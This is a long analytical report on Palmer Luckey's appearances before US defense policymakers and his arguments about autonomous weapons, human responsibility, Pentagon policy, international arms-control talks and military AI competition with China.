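# Palmer Luckey's talks to defense policymakers at the Reagan National Defense Forum, Hill and Valley and similar gatherings

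## Where Luckey spoke, and what record survives

Palmer Luckey is an American entrepreneur who founded the virtual-reality company Oculus and co-founded Anduril Industries, a maker of autonomous aircraft, submarines, sensors and weapons, in 2017. Since 2018 he has pressed his views on American lawmakers, officials and officers. He talks about autonomous weapons (machines that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action), China, and how the Pentagon buys arms. The most important gatherings for this report are two annual events, the Reagan National Defense Forum in California and the Hill and Valley Forum in Washington. There are fewer records of Luckey speaking on their main stages than his fame would suggest, and much of what survives comes from podcasts, interviews and other people's recollections.

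Luckey comes from Long Beach, California, where his mother homeschooled him. In a talk that the Hoover Institution (2026) published, he traced his interest in defense to a teenage job at an Army-funded research center, on a program that used virtual reality to treat veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. He dropped out of college to build the Oculus headset and sold his company to Facebook in 2014, at 21, for about $2 billion. When he started another company, his investors feared he would compete with Facebook on headsets out of resentment and told him to work on whatever mattered most to the country. He told Fortune (2024) that he took the advice and that Anduril turned to surveillance towers for the US border and to drones, some of which went to Ukraine.

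Anduril's core product is Lattice, software that merges data from many sensors into one picture and uses it to direct machines. In 2018 the company was a start-up seeking Pentagon business. By May 2026 it had about 7,000 employees, and Peter Robinson, who interviewed Luckey for the Hoover talk, put its expected revenue for the year at about $4.3 billion and its value at around $60 billion. Luckey had complained about the big arms companies as a newcomer in 2018, but by 2026 Anduril was nearly one of them, which matters for interpreting his later talks.

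### The two forums

Around the first weekend of December, the Reagan Foundation hosts the Reagan National Defense Forum at the former president's library in Simi Valley, California. The foundation's *RNDF Agenda* for 2017 lists about 700 attendees: members of Congress, the Pentagon's civilian and military leaders, former officials, defense companies, reporters and some of the general public. The speakers are among the most senior people in American defense policy. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the lunchtime keynote, followed by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the chief executives of Lockheed Martin, RTX and Northrop Grumman spoke on panels during the day. There were invitation-only dinners the evening before.

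The newer Hill and Valley forum began in 2022, when Jacob Helberg, then a little-known adviser to technology companies, hosted a dinner on Washington's Embassy Row for about 100 venture capitalists and lawmakers. According to the Daily Herald's *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules*, he wanted legislators to get to know the few Silicon Valley firms trying to sell defense technology to the government. More dinners followed, then a first public conference in May 2024. At the 2026 forum, which Munis (2026) covered for Fortune, the Speaker of the House gave the keynote and artificial intelligence was the main topic.

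Hill and Valley has a financial tie to Anduril. Helberg runs the forum with Christian Garrett, of the investment firm 137 Ventures, and Delian Asparouhov, a partner at Peter Thiel's venture capital firm Founders Fund. Founders Fund helped start Anduril, invested in it, and sponsored the forum's dinner in 2024. Trae Stephens, Anduril's chairman, is also a partner there. So when an Anduril executive speaks at the forum, one of its three organizers works for a firm that profits if Anduril wins contracts. In the Daily Herald article, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that the forum's circle would really like the government to "pump a bunch of money into their products". Helberg defended the self-interest more than he denied it, replying that companies also made money arming the country in the Second World War, and that the country gained more.

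These audiences matter to Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, because they include the people who decide what the Pentagon can buy. The clearest evidence comes from his colleague Christian Brose, Anduril's president, in *Funding the Force* (2025), the Reagan Foundation's transcript of a panel at the 2025 forum. Brose thanked a fellow panelist, Representative Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee that writes the defense budget, for funding the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. He credited that money with several Anduril programs that "never would've happened" otherwise. The third panelist, Representative Pat Ryan, described a session at which his caucus on defense modernization collected suggestions that went straight into amendments to the yearly defense bill.

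### Luckey's own appearances

The record begins with the Reagan Foundation's agenda, *Reagan National Defense Forum* (2018), which lists Luckey on a morning panel in Simi Valley on 1 December 2018, titled "A View of Defense from Silicon Valley". It also lists Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, Michael Brown, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Rachel Olney, the founder of a start-up called Geosite. The foundation's *Reagan National Defense Forum Press Guidelines* (2018) allowed accredited reporters to attend every panel, but no recording or report of what Luckey said on this one has turned up, and the agenda shows only that the organizers expected him to speak.

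The surviving record from that forum is an interview Luckey gave to Vago Muradian, the editor of a trade outlet. Defense & Aerospace Report published the full transcript as *Anduril's Luckey on His New Company, Defense Innovation* (2018). Its heading gives the date as November, but Luckey refers back to a keynote by Defense Secretary James Mattis, which the agenda lists for 11 a.m. on 1 December, so the interview must have taken place after that. It is by far the best early source because it preserves whole chains of reasoning and the points where Luckey backed off. He gave a figure for Chinese theft of American intellectual property but warned that he couldn't stand behind it. When asked how to protect that property, he declined to answer, saying he was no expert.

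In the interview, Muradian asked good questions but rarely contested Luckey's answers. Two defense contractors, L3 Technologies and Leonardo DRS, sponsored the coverage, but their sponsorship seems unlikely to have biased it in Luckey's favor, since he spent part of the conversation criticizing established contractors. Still, a trade outlet that depends on the industry's money is an unlikely place for anyone to ask whether the weapons should exist.

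Luckey returned to the forum in December 2021 and recorded an episode of the Reagan Institute's podcast, Reaganism (2021). He and the host, Roger Zakheim, discussed virtual reality, defense technology and the technological contest among the United States, China and Russia. No transcript has turned up. The published description shows that he was at the library and which subjects he discussed, but it isn't enough to attribute any particular claim to him.

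The Hill and Valley organizers launched a podcast in June 2023 and chose Luckey as the first guest. The time stamps in the Hill & Valley Forum's *E1* give a rough idea of the hosts' priorities. Nearly ten minutes went to banning Chinese hardware and software, about four to whether the United States could win a second Cold War, and one to lobbying. The episode was a long conversation with three sympathetic hosts, one of them from Founders Fund, though the shared name makes it easy to confuse with a speech to the forum.

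On 27 September 2023 Luckey was due to speak in Washington at POLITICO's *AI & Tech Summit* (2023), whose web page also lists Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats. They were scheduled separately, with Lieu on a 3:30 panel about trust in machines, Markey in an interview at 4:00, and Luckey at 5:00 for 20 minutes with Kevin Baron, the editorial director of POLITICO's events arm. No transcript of Luckey's session has turned up either.

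Two years later, on 8 October 2025, he talked in Washington with Bari Weiss, the founder of The Free Press and by then editor-in-chief of CBS News, before an audience of paying Free Press subscribers. The Free Press' recording, *Palmer Luckey and the Future of American Power*, runs for an hour and 25 minutes. The Washington Times (2025) published only a handful of quotations, along with a mention of his flip-flops and mullet and some praise from Republican senators. The quotations are good evidence of those particular remarks, but the article leaves out Weiss's questions and most of his reasoning.

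The least documented of Luckey's talks was to his most powerful audience. On 18 March 2026 he had a private lunch on Capitol Hill with Republican senators, including Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee. The only public account is in The Washington Times (2026), whose reporter spoke to senators afterwards. They recalled discussing missile stockpiles, the weapons then being used up in the war with Iran, and ways to make more of them. Senator Rick Scott remembered Luckey urging a steep increase in rocket production and a search for alternatives. According to the newspaper, Anduril's recent $20 billion Pentagon contract for Lattice did not come up.

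These accounts show who came, roughly what they discussed and that most of the guests liked him. "We should have him back every week," Wicker said. The accounts don't give Luckey's words or show whether any senator pushed back, and every witness belonged to the same party. The article also places Wicker in Kentucky instead of Mississippi. That error is trivial, but without a transcript readers can't check for more serious ones. The Washington Times, which ran the article, says on its page for the *Reagan National Defense Forum* that it is "proud to be a part of" the event. Luckey also had reason to impress people besides the senators that month. He was giving interviews all week, with a factory about to open in Ohio and Anduril preparing for a possible stock market listing.

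On 7 May 2026 Luckey returned to the Reagan Library for the talk with Robinson. The Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, hosted it at a dinner during its spring retreat, so it was not part of the defense forum despite the venue. The institute's *An Evening with Palmer Luckey* (2026) lists tickets at $350, or $150 for young professionals. The Hoover Institution's transcript makes the talk the fullest late source and a natural counterpart to the 2018 interview. At one point in it Robinson puts Chinese military spending below "500 million", where he or the transcriber plainly meant billion. Robinson was also a gentle interviewer. He asked whether Luckey worried about when Anduril would turn a profit, but let the matter drop a moment later.

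The most recent talk on record is an interview with the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, in autumn 2026. Luckey gave it days before Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future weapons that Luckey co-leads. Terrill (2026) quoted parts of the interview for Defense News in *Anduril's Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles*. Defense News tagged the story with the name of that month's Army trade show, but Luckey was not speaking there.

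### Who spoke for Anduril on the main stages

Anduril has sent people other than Luckey to speak at Hill and Valley. Matthew Steckman, an Anduril executive, appeared in 2024 with Senator Mike Rounds and two investors. In the blurb for the recording, *Joe Lonsdale, Josh Wolfe, Matt Steckman, and Senator Mike Rounds* (2024), the organizers state as fact that no large contractor would share a customer's risk as Anduril did on an Australian submarine. That is a sales argument, and a reason to be cautious about trusting their summaries. In 2025 Brian Schimpf, an Anduril co-founder, discussed weapons buying with Mike Waltz, then President Trump's national security adviser. Helberg, Asparouhov and Garrett include the session in the episode list of *The Hill & Valley Forum Podcast*.

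Stephens spoke on 24 March 2026, six days after Luckey's lunch with the senators, and was much ruder about Congress than anything the senators reported hearing from Luckey. "Our federal government is not doing its job," he told an audience of executives and policymakers, in a speech that Mike Stone covered for Reuters. He criticized Silicon Valley nearly as harshly for its years of refusing Pentagon work.

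The usual speaker at the Reagan forum is Brose, who once ran the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee. He was on a panel about the Middle East in 2021 and on the budget panel with Calvert on 6 December 2025. Hegseth toured Anduril's campus in Costa Mesa the day before the budget panel. Morgan (2025), in *Hegseth Lays Out Trump's 'America First' Military Strategy*, quotes Luckey on the company's manufacturing in his account of the visit, but the only guide he names is Andrew Nuss, from Anduril's maritime division.

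The 2018 panel is the only Reagan forum appearance by Luckey for which a listing has turned up. The Reagan Foundation's *Reagan National Defense Forum* (2019), *RNDF Agenda* (2021) and *RNDF Agenda* (2022) do not list him, and neither does the 2025 agenda. Nothing has turned up to show whether he spoke in 2020, 2023 or 2024. There is also no record of him at the December 2026 forum, though as of 5 December it is early to expect one. These sources may miss other appearances, since in 2021 he was at the library recording a podcast and the agenda does not mention it.

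The Washington record is also incomplete. The Hill & Valley Forum's web page of past speakers and attendees lists Schimpf but not Luckey, though it also omits Steckman, who certainly spoke. No record has turned up of Luckey at the early dinners on Embassy Row. The Daily Herald's article names several guests from those years, including Thiel, the investor Vinod Khosla and Senator Scott, but the first dinner alone had about 100 guests, and most of the names were never published.

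## Autonomous weapons and human responsibility

Luckey made his fullest early argument for autonomous weapons in the 2018 interview with Muradian at the Reagan forum. He began with a division of labor in which machines do what they do best and people do the rest. His example was Lattice, which would tag every person, car and drone across a large area, predict their next moves and send this information to soldiers' headsets. No human staff could watch that much at once. He didn't say what people do best, but the rest of the interview suggests he meant choosing goals and targets.

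Luckey said in the Defense & Aerospace Report transcript that a person might not make every decision, but that every decision a machine makes should go to "a human at the responsibility level", so that nobody can simply blame the machine. He warned that "infinite diffusion of responsibility" leads to "really scary ethical outcomes". If the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander and the operator each hold a small share of the blame, none of them has much reason to be careful. Luckey did not say which person should be responsible, or whether that person should face a court-martial or only be recorded as responsible.

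The principle separates deciding from being responsible, which usually go together in war. A soldier who aims a rifle and fires does both. Suppose an officer sends an armed drone to patrol a stretch of road for two hours and attack any armored vehicle it finds. Enemy jamming cuts the radio link, and twenty minutes later the drone's software classifies a tracked vehicle on its camera as armored. If a person must make each decision, the drone has to hold fire, because nobody can confirm the target. But the drone may fire if a person only has to be responsible, and the officer who chose the road, the hours and the type of target is then responsible for the result. This holds even if the vehicle was a bulldozer clearing rubble and the strike killed someone whom nobody specifically chose to kill.

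Luckey's examples that day were surveillance drones, so he did not address this case, but his wording would allow the weapon to fire. Pentagon policy at the time, set out in the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, allowed this for weapons officially approved as fully autonomous. It did not allow a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft that had lost its link to attack targets that no authorized person had selected.

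### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a rule like Luckey's cannot work for highly autonomous weapons. Sparrow holds that war is morally tolerable only if someone can justly be held responsible for each death. In his view, it would be unfair to blame the programmers, because a system that learns will do things they could not foresee, and they may have warned the buyer of this. It would also be unfair to blame the commander if the machine really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders don't determine whom it kills. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who have too much independence for a commander to control fully and too little understanding to bear the blame themselves. He concludes that there is a responsibility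 gap, and that appointing someone to take responsibility would only create a scapegoat.

Luckey's best reply is that militaries already hold officers responsible for things they didn't choose. A ship's captain answers for a grounding that happened while he was asleep, and an artillery officer answers for shells that land on people he never saw. Blaming them seems fair because they accepted command knowing the risks. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that merely miss sometimes, but he objects when the machine's choices go beyond what the officer could reasonably expect. The dispute therefore depends on how predictable the weapon is.

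*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, about two years earlier, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. They were probably the first people to die that way. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the selected area that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Under Luckey's principle, whoever launched the drones is responsible. But the principle forbids little, because an officer can accept full responsibility for a weapon that does not distinguish one person from another inside the area he has marked.

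### Jamming

The practical reason for letting a machine act alone is that an enemy may cut its link to its operators. Muradian said that Russia and China had invested heavily in electronic warfare, and asked how a force that depends on networks could cope. Luckey replied that artificial intelligence would make American systems harder to jam. The pilot of a Predator drone flies it from the ground over a radio link, and without that link, he said, "you're going to have a pretty bad time". Operators instead gave Anduril's helicopter drones a task, such as going to a place and finding all the white cars. An onboard computer did the flying and looking, so the drone could carry on "in some capacity" after losing contact. Luckey also wanted machines to communicate by sound, visible light and infrared as well as radio, because an enemy would struggle to block them all.

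Luckey was right about the control link, but an enemy can also attack a drone's satellite navigation. Muradian had mentioned GPS jamming, and Luckey's answer did not deal with it. GPS signals are faint when they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out and a more sophisticated transmitter can imitate them. A drone ordered to attack armor inside a certain area will search the wrong place if its position is false. Motion sensors and cameras that compare the ground with a stored map help, but the sensors drift and the cameras need a clear view. A remote pilot watching the video might notice that a village was in the wrong place, while a drone working alone has only its own checks.

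Deceiving the sensors is a bigger problem. An inflatable tank with a heater inside can look real to a thermal camera, and once a drone has been tasked, nobody checks the target again. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons lists things that can make a weapon attack the wrong target, including degraded communications, enemy cyberattacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys.

One of Luckey's examples was a drone that would "tell me when a person is crossing that perimeter", but a jammed drone can't send that alert until it regains contact. A drone can attack without reporting back, so the jamming argument is strongest for lethal missions, where the question of responsibility is hardest.

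In Luckey's defense, no weapon is immune to countermeasures, and decoys fool human pilots too. A drone that a clever enemy can sometimes trick may be better than one that any enemy with a powerful transmitter can disable.

### Soldiers who pick the targets

Muradian also asked how people would fight in ten or 20 years. Luckey began to say ten, then settled on 20 or 30, which would be between 2038 and 2048. He predicted that soldiers would then carry a sidearm at most and act as "intelligent human target designators", while autonomous ground and air vehicles would carry the main weapons.

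Luckey's reason was that he wanted to bring the infantry's casualty rate in line with everyone else's. He recalled Mattis saying in his keynote that close-combat infantry made up about 4 percent of the force and suffered 85 percent of its casualties, though he hedged the 4 percent with "I think". If those figures are right, an infantry soldier is more than 130 times as likely to become a casualty as the average member of the rest of the force, and matching the two rates would mean preventing over 99 percent of infantry casualties. Taking away the rifle would not do that, because someone who designates targets still has to be near the enemy, or at least near enough to judge what a sensor shows, and the enemy would have good reason to hunt for that person first.

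The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the jamming argument. A person would still choose each target, but that choice has to reach the weapon, and an enemy can try to block it. Luckey's mixed communications would help a soldier direct a nearby vehicle but would do much less for an aircraft hundreds of miles away, because light, sound and infrared work best over short distances.

By the Reagan Library talk in May 2026, Luckey was more interested in the shortage of sailors. He told Robinson that the Navy needed about a thousand ships, not 300, and would never find enough people to crew them the usual way. Some ships would sail without a crew, and many more would have small crews, such as an aircraft carrier with 120 people instead of 5,000. This is a more modest use of autonomy than the 2018 forecast suggests, since most of the jobs he wanted to automate, such as fighting corrosion, don't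 involve choosing targets.

### Predictable machines

Robinson then raised the issue of unpredictability, which Sparrow's objection depends on, by reading out a passage in which former secretary of state Henry Kissinger warned that nobody can tell exactly what will happen when AI fighter planes on both sides meet. Luckey said he "fundamentally" disagreed. According to the Hoover Institution transcript, he said that engineers can build "formally verifiable" software, meaning software they can mathematically prove will do what its specification requires. Such software can respond exactly the same way every time. He guessed that Kissinger was thinking of large language models such as ChatGPT, whose answers vary and are sometimes made up, and said that the AI in a fighter jet is radically different.

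Luckey's example was telling a Chinese destroyer from a fishing boat. A destroyer has a distinctive heat signature, outline, radio emissions and wake, and he said he would bet his life on every such identification. That is plausible, but a destroyer is about as easy to identify as any target in war, because it is huge and unmistakably military. Sensor readings of a white car, by contrast, can't establish whether it is carrying a family or a militia commander.

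A consistent system can also be inaccurate. If it mistakes a particular ferry for a warship, it will make the same mistake every time it gets the same data. A formal proof can show only that software meets its specification, and it is very hard to specify what a combatant looks like to a camera. Luckey also did not really answer Kissinger's worry about two systems interacting. Even if both sides' software is consistent, neither side can predict the encounter, because neither has the other's code.

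Commanders also send human pilots into fights whose outcomes nobody can predict. An air force can fly an autonomous jet against many mock opponents and learn how it tends to behave. This testing would not remove the uncertainty, but an officer could then know enough to accept responsibility for the jet honestly.

Luckey ended by telling the audience, "Don't trust me." He pointed out that he was making billions from weapons, and advised anyone worried to ask the people in the military who have to use them. He suggested the Air Force's experimental operations unit, which flies Anduril's own FQ-44 jet. Not all soldiers would give the answer he expects. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for keeping human judgment, drawing on a 27-hour firefight that his Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009. His title also supports Luckey's case a little, as a reminder that people make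 terrible mistakes without machines.

### Judging weapons one at a time

Luckey had been blunter at TED in April 2025, where he spoke to a general audience rather than policymakers. Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey* quotes his objection to people who refuse AI on principle. He said there is no moral high ground in refusing to give mines the ability to tell a school bus from Russian armor, or in using remote control if an enemy can win by jamming it. *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) uses a neater version in its headline, that there is no moral high ground in "using inferior technology", but this version does not appear in Defence Connect's account of the TED session.

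The mine is a good example for Luckey because it already explodes without a human decision, so enabling it to recognize a bus can only help. The example is less useful for deciding whether a machine should replace a person who would have looked before firing. At TED, Luckey proposed going "problem by problem", asking each time whether the use is ethical and whether people are taking responsibility for it.

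The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, also distinguishes between weapons, but wants the distinctions written into law. *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target human beings or whose effects people cannot adequately understand and predict. It recommended limiting other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration and situation of use, and requiring that people supervise them and be able to step in. Luckey's destroyer could meet these conditions at sea, away from civilian ships, but the Bakhmut drones would not, regardless of who took responsibility for launching them.

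Luckey could reply that the ban on targeting people would most help an enemy who fights on foot, and that a machine might one day tell soldiers from civilians better than a frightened 20-year-old can. If that happened, the ban would lead to more civilian deaths. This is a serious argument, but it needs evidence about targeting people, and his example was about targeting a warship.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks this way of judging weapons is too narrow. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she suggests asking whether current practice is "likely to propel us into a more violent future". Each weapon might pass Luckey's test even if together they made war easier to start. Luckey would answer that strong weapons prevent wars, which is a claim more about deterrence than autonomy.

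### Government or company

Luckey wants elected government to set the limits. He told the New York Post in early March 2026 that the decision should be "in the hands of the people". *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) reports his argument that a defense company that goes beyond what the law requires in choosing whom to work with gives its unelected executives "de facto control over U.S. foreign policy". Luckey said he would follow the government's rules on whom he can sell to, whoever is president.

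The occasion was a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon wanted contract changes that would remove safeguards against using the models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience accede", though he also said it had far more in common with the department than differences. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for companies from hostile countries, and Anthropic went to court.

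*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that a federal court in California ruled in August that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

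Luckey's argument is stronger when a company chooses its customers than when it limits how they use its products. If Anduril sold missiles to a country against Washington's wishes, it would be conducting its own foreign policy. Anthropic was willing to supply the Pentagon but objected to two uses of its product. The Pentagon could also go elsewhere, and OpenAI and xAI soon agreed to provide their models. It is hard to see how a supplier with willing competitors controls foreign policy. Luckey's best reply is that switching gets harder once a model is embedded in military systems, and a company that can restrict it during a war has real power. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI addressed this fear. It bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026).

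Luckey's technical argument gives Anthropic some support. Two months after the Post interview, he told the Reagan Library audience that language models, which Anthropic sells, hallucinate and behave unpredictably. He could still consistently say that the Pentagon should make that judgment itself. His principle also conflicts little with his business interests, since Anduril wants to build the weapons that the government wants to buy.

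### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon sets limits on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it can rewrite without a vote in Congress. The latest public version, from January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). This requirement is close to Luckey's position in 2018. An officer can exercise that judgment when ordering the mission, and nobody has to approve each shot.

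The directive is more specific than Luckey about what the officer needs from the machine. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote that it requires weapons to work as intended, operate within geographic limits and allow people to terminate their use. An operator can't send a stop command to the jammed drone on the road, so its built-in limits on area and time have to stop it.

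The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw its 2023 update, told Breaking Defense. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy defense secretary can waive most of the review for urgent military need. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. Luckey could fairly say that the directive still requires more scrutiny than most countries are known to apply. Congress has since added a section on waiver notification to the fiscal 2026 defense act.

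The directive's wording may already have changed. Trump's June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, so the new text was due in early September. No published version had appeared by early December. Gallego feared that a hurried rewrite would shorten testing and weaken human judgment. A Senate defense bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress, but it doesn't explain what human judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that Hegseth proposed the command in October and that an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for establishing it.

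### The talks in Geneva

Governments could also set limits together, and under his own principle Luckey would have to obey a treaty that the United States joined. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Halfway through a week-long conference in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding agreement.

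The delegations seeking a treaty did not get a commitment to one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafting for Lex International, which favors a treaty. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the other delegations dropped it in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also removed. Under the final text, governments are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but the text does not specify whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome.

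At TED, Luckey had dismissed the idea of keeping autonomous weapons out of use. Missiles that seek out enemy radars have existed for decades, he said, and American destroyers can already fire on targets automatically. He is right about the history, but it doesn't show that limits are impossible. The convention's existing rules cover mines that were already in service, and governments banned chemical weapons long after armies had used them in the First World War. Russia's conduct in Geneva supports Luckey better. A country that won't agree even to negotiate might not keep to a treaty, which would put the countries that did at a disadvantage. Supporters of a treaty can answer that it would still bind the states that joined, including many that might buy these weapons. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armies have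 used such drones only in select instances so far, and they want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate easily.

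## China and the race for military AI

In the 2018 interview at the Reagan forum, transcribed by Defense & Aerospace Report, Muradian asked Luckey what the United States had to do to stay ahead of its rivals in AI. Luckey talked about making people responsible for machines and about data. AI developers can move faster on some problems with more training examples. Luckey said China was starting to use AI to watch its population and would gather "a massive training set of over a billion people". He thought the United States would never match that because Americans would not accept such surveillance, so it had to apply AI immediately in the fields where it already led, which he listed as industry, enterprise and national security. American forces operate all over the world, often in several conflicts at once, and he wanted to turn that experience into training data that China could not get.

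OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained their leading 2026 models on vast amounts of text and computer code, much of it from the public internet, and then on human ratings and problems whose answers a computer can check. Surveillance footage adds little to that, and Chinese labs have used much the same methods. *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, told the 2026 Hill and Valley forum that China has AI only through "distillation attacks". Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one, so Sankar too was attributing China's progress to copying American models rather than to surveillance. His claim is an exaggeration, since DeepSeek and other Chinese labs have published useful training methods of their own.

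China has not overtaken the United States in AI. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). As of December, the strongest public models are still American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Chinese labs seem shorter of chips than of data. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers.

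Luckey's premise is sounder for surveillance, because recordings of crowds do help train software to recognize faces and predict where people will go. As he described it that day, Lattice was supposed to label people and predict their movements, so he may have been generalizing from his own product.

His advice was sounder than the premise behind it. Software that identifies warships needs radar and thermal recordings of warships, which navies have and the internet mostly lacks. But extensive war experience isn't always relevant. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan mostly filmed insurgents who couldn't shoot them down or jam them, so that footage would be of little use for training software to fight the Chinese navy.

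### Putin's remark

Luckey also thought Russia was ahead in AI, or at least that Russia believed it was. He interrupted Muradian to quote Vladimir Putin's line that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and argued that Putin would never say this if he expected the United States to win. Luckey said Americans should be "terrified" of Putin's confidence.

Putin's remark is evidence of confidence only if a confident leader is more likely to make it than a worried one. If there were a 60 percent chance that a confident Putin would say it, and a 50 percent chance that a worried Putin would say it to rouse his country, then hearing it should raise the odds that he is confident by only a fifth. He seems to have been trying to rouse people, since he was speaking to schoolchildren at the start of the 2017 school year. He also told them that nobody should monopolize AI and that Russia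 would share what it learned.

Nine years later, no Russian model is among the world's best, but Luckey still quoted the line at a founders' event, in a conversation that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm and Anduril investor, published as *Palmer Luckey on Hardware, Building, and the Next Frontiers of Innovation* (2026).

虎嗅网's *一个被中国制裁的美国天才军火商，在里根图书馆把中国夸上了天……* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, later made a similar inference about Luckey's praise of Chinese engineers at the Reagan Library that May. It argues that he must be telling the truth because China has sanctioned him and he has no reason to flatter it. But he does have a reason, because he sells weapons and Washington will want more of them the more capable China looks.

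### Companies with business in China

Near the end of the 2018 interview, Muradian brought up Google and Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to find objects in drone video. Luckey said a multinational that earns money in China, or hopes to, may have "hundreds of billions of reasons to not prioritize the United States military". Officials should not assume that a company is on their side just because its headquarters is in America.

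Google did leave Maven. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and in June it told them it would not renew the contract. The employees were objecting to military work, not protecting sales in China, where Google had closed its search engine in 2010. Luckey had some grounds for suspicion, though, because Google was developing a censored search engine for China, which it later abandoned.

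The big technology companies have since done substantial business with the military. In December 2022 the Pentagon picked Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud-computing work worth up to $9 billion in total. In July 2025 it gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for advanced AI. Some employees still object. Robinson told the Reagan Library audience in May 2026 that Google's staff had just done "it again", but the news report he read out described only an open letter from more than 600 workers raising concerns about Google's talks with the Pentagon.

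A company's revenue from China has not reliably predicted whether it resists the Pentagon. Anthropic, which fought the Pentagon most openly in 2026, had stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies the year before. Elon Musk's car company Tesla has a huge factory in Shanghai, yet Musk supplies the Pentagon with rockets and AI and leads Project Meridian with Luckey. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), Luckey backed the decision to blacklist Anthropic and said he would have gone further. His complaint, which was unrelated to China, was that executives were overruling elected officials.

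It's harder to rule out that a company would sign a Pentagon contract and then quietly hold back to avoid angering Beijing, since outsiders might never find out. Officials have good reason to ask suppliers about their income from China. But the companies Luckey was describing compete with his own, Anduril, which has no Chinese customers to lose.

In November 2026 Luckey defended the chipmaker Nvidia, the kind of company he had warned about. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with an executive at a company under investigation for allegedly smuggling Nvidia chips into China. "China wants Jensen out, so I want him in," Luckey said at the New York Times' DealBook Summit. He argued that Beijing wants its own chip industry, so Huang was helping Chinese AI companies against their government's wishes.

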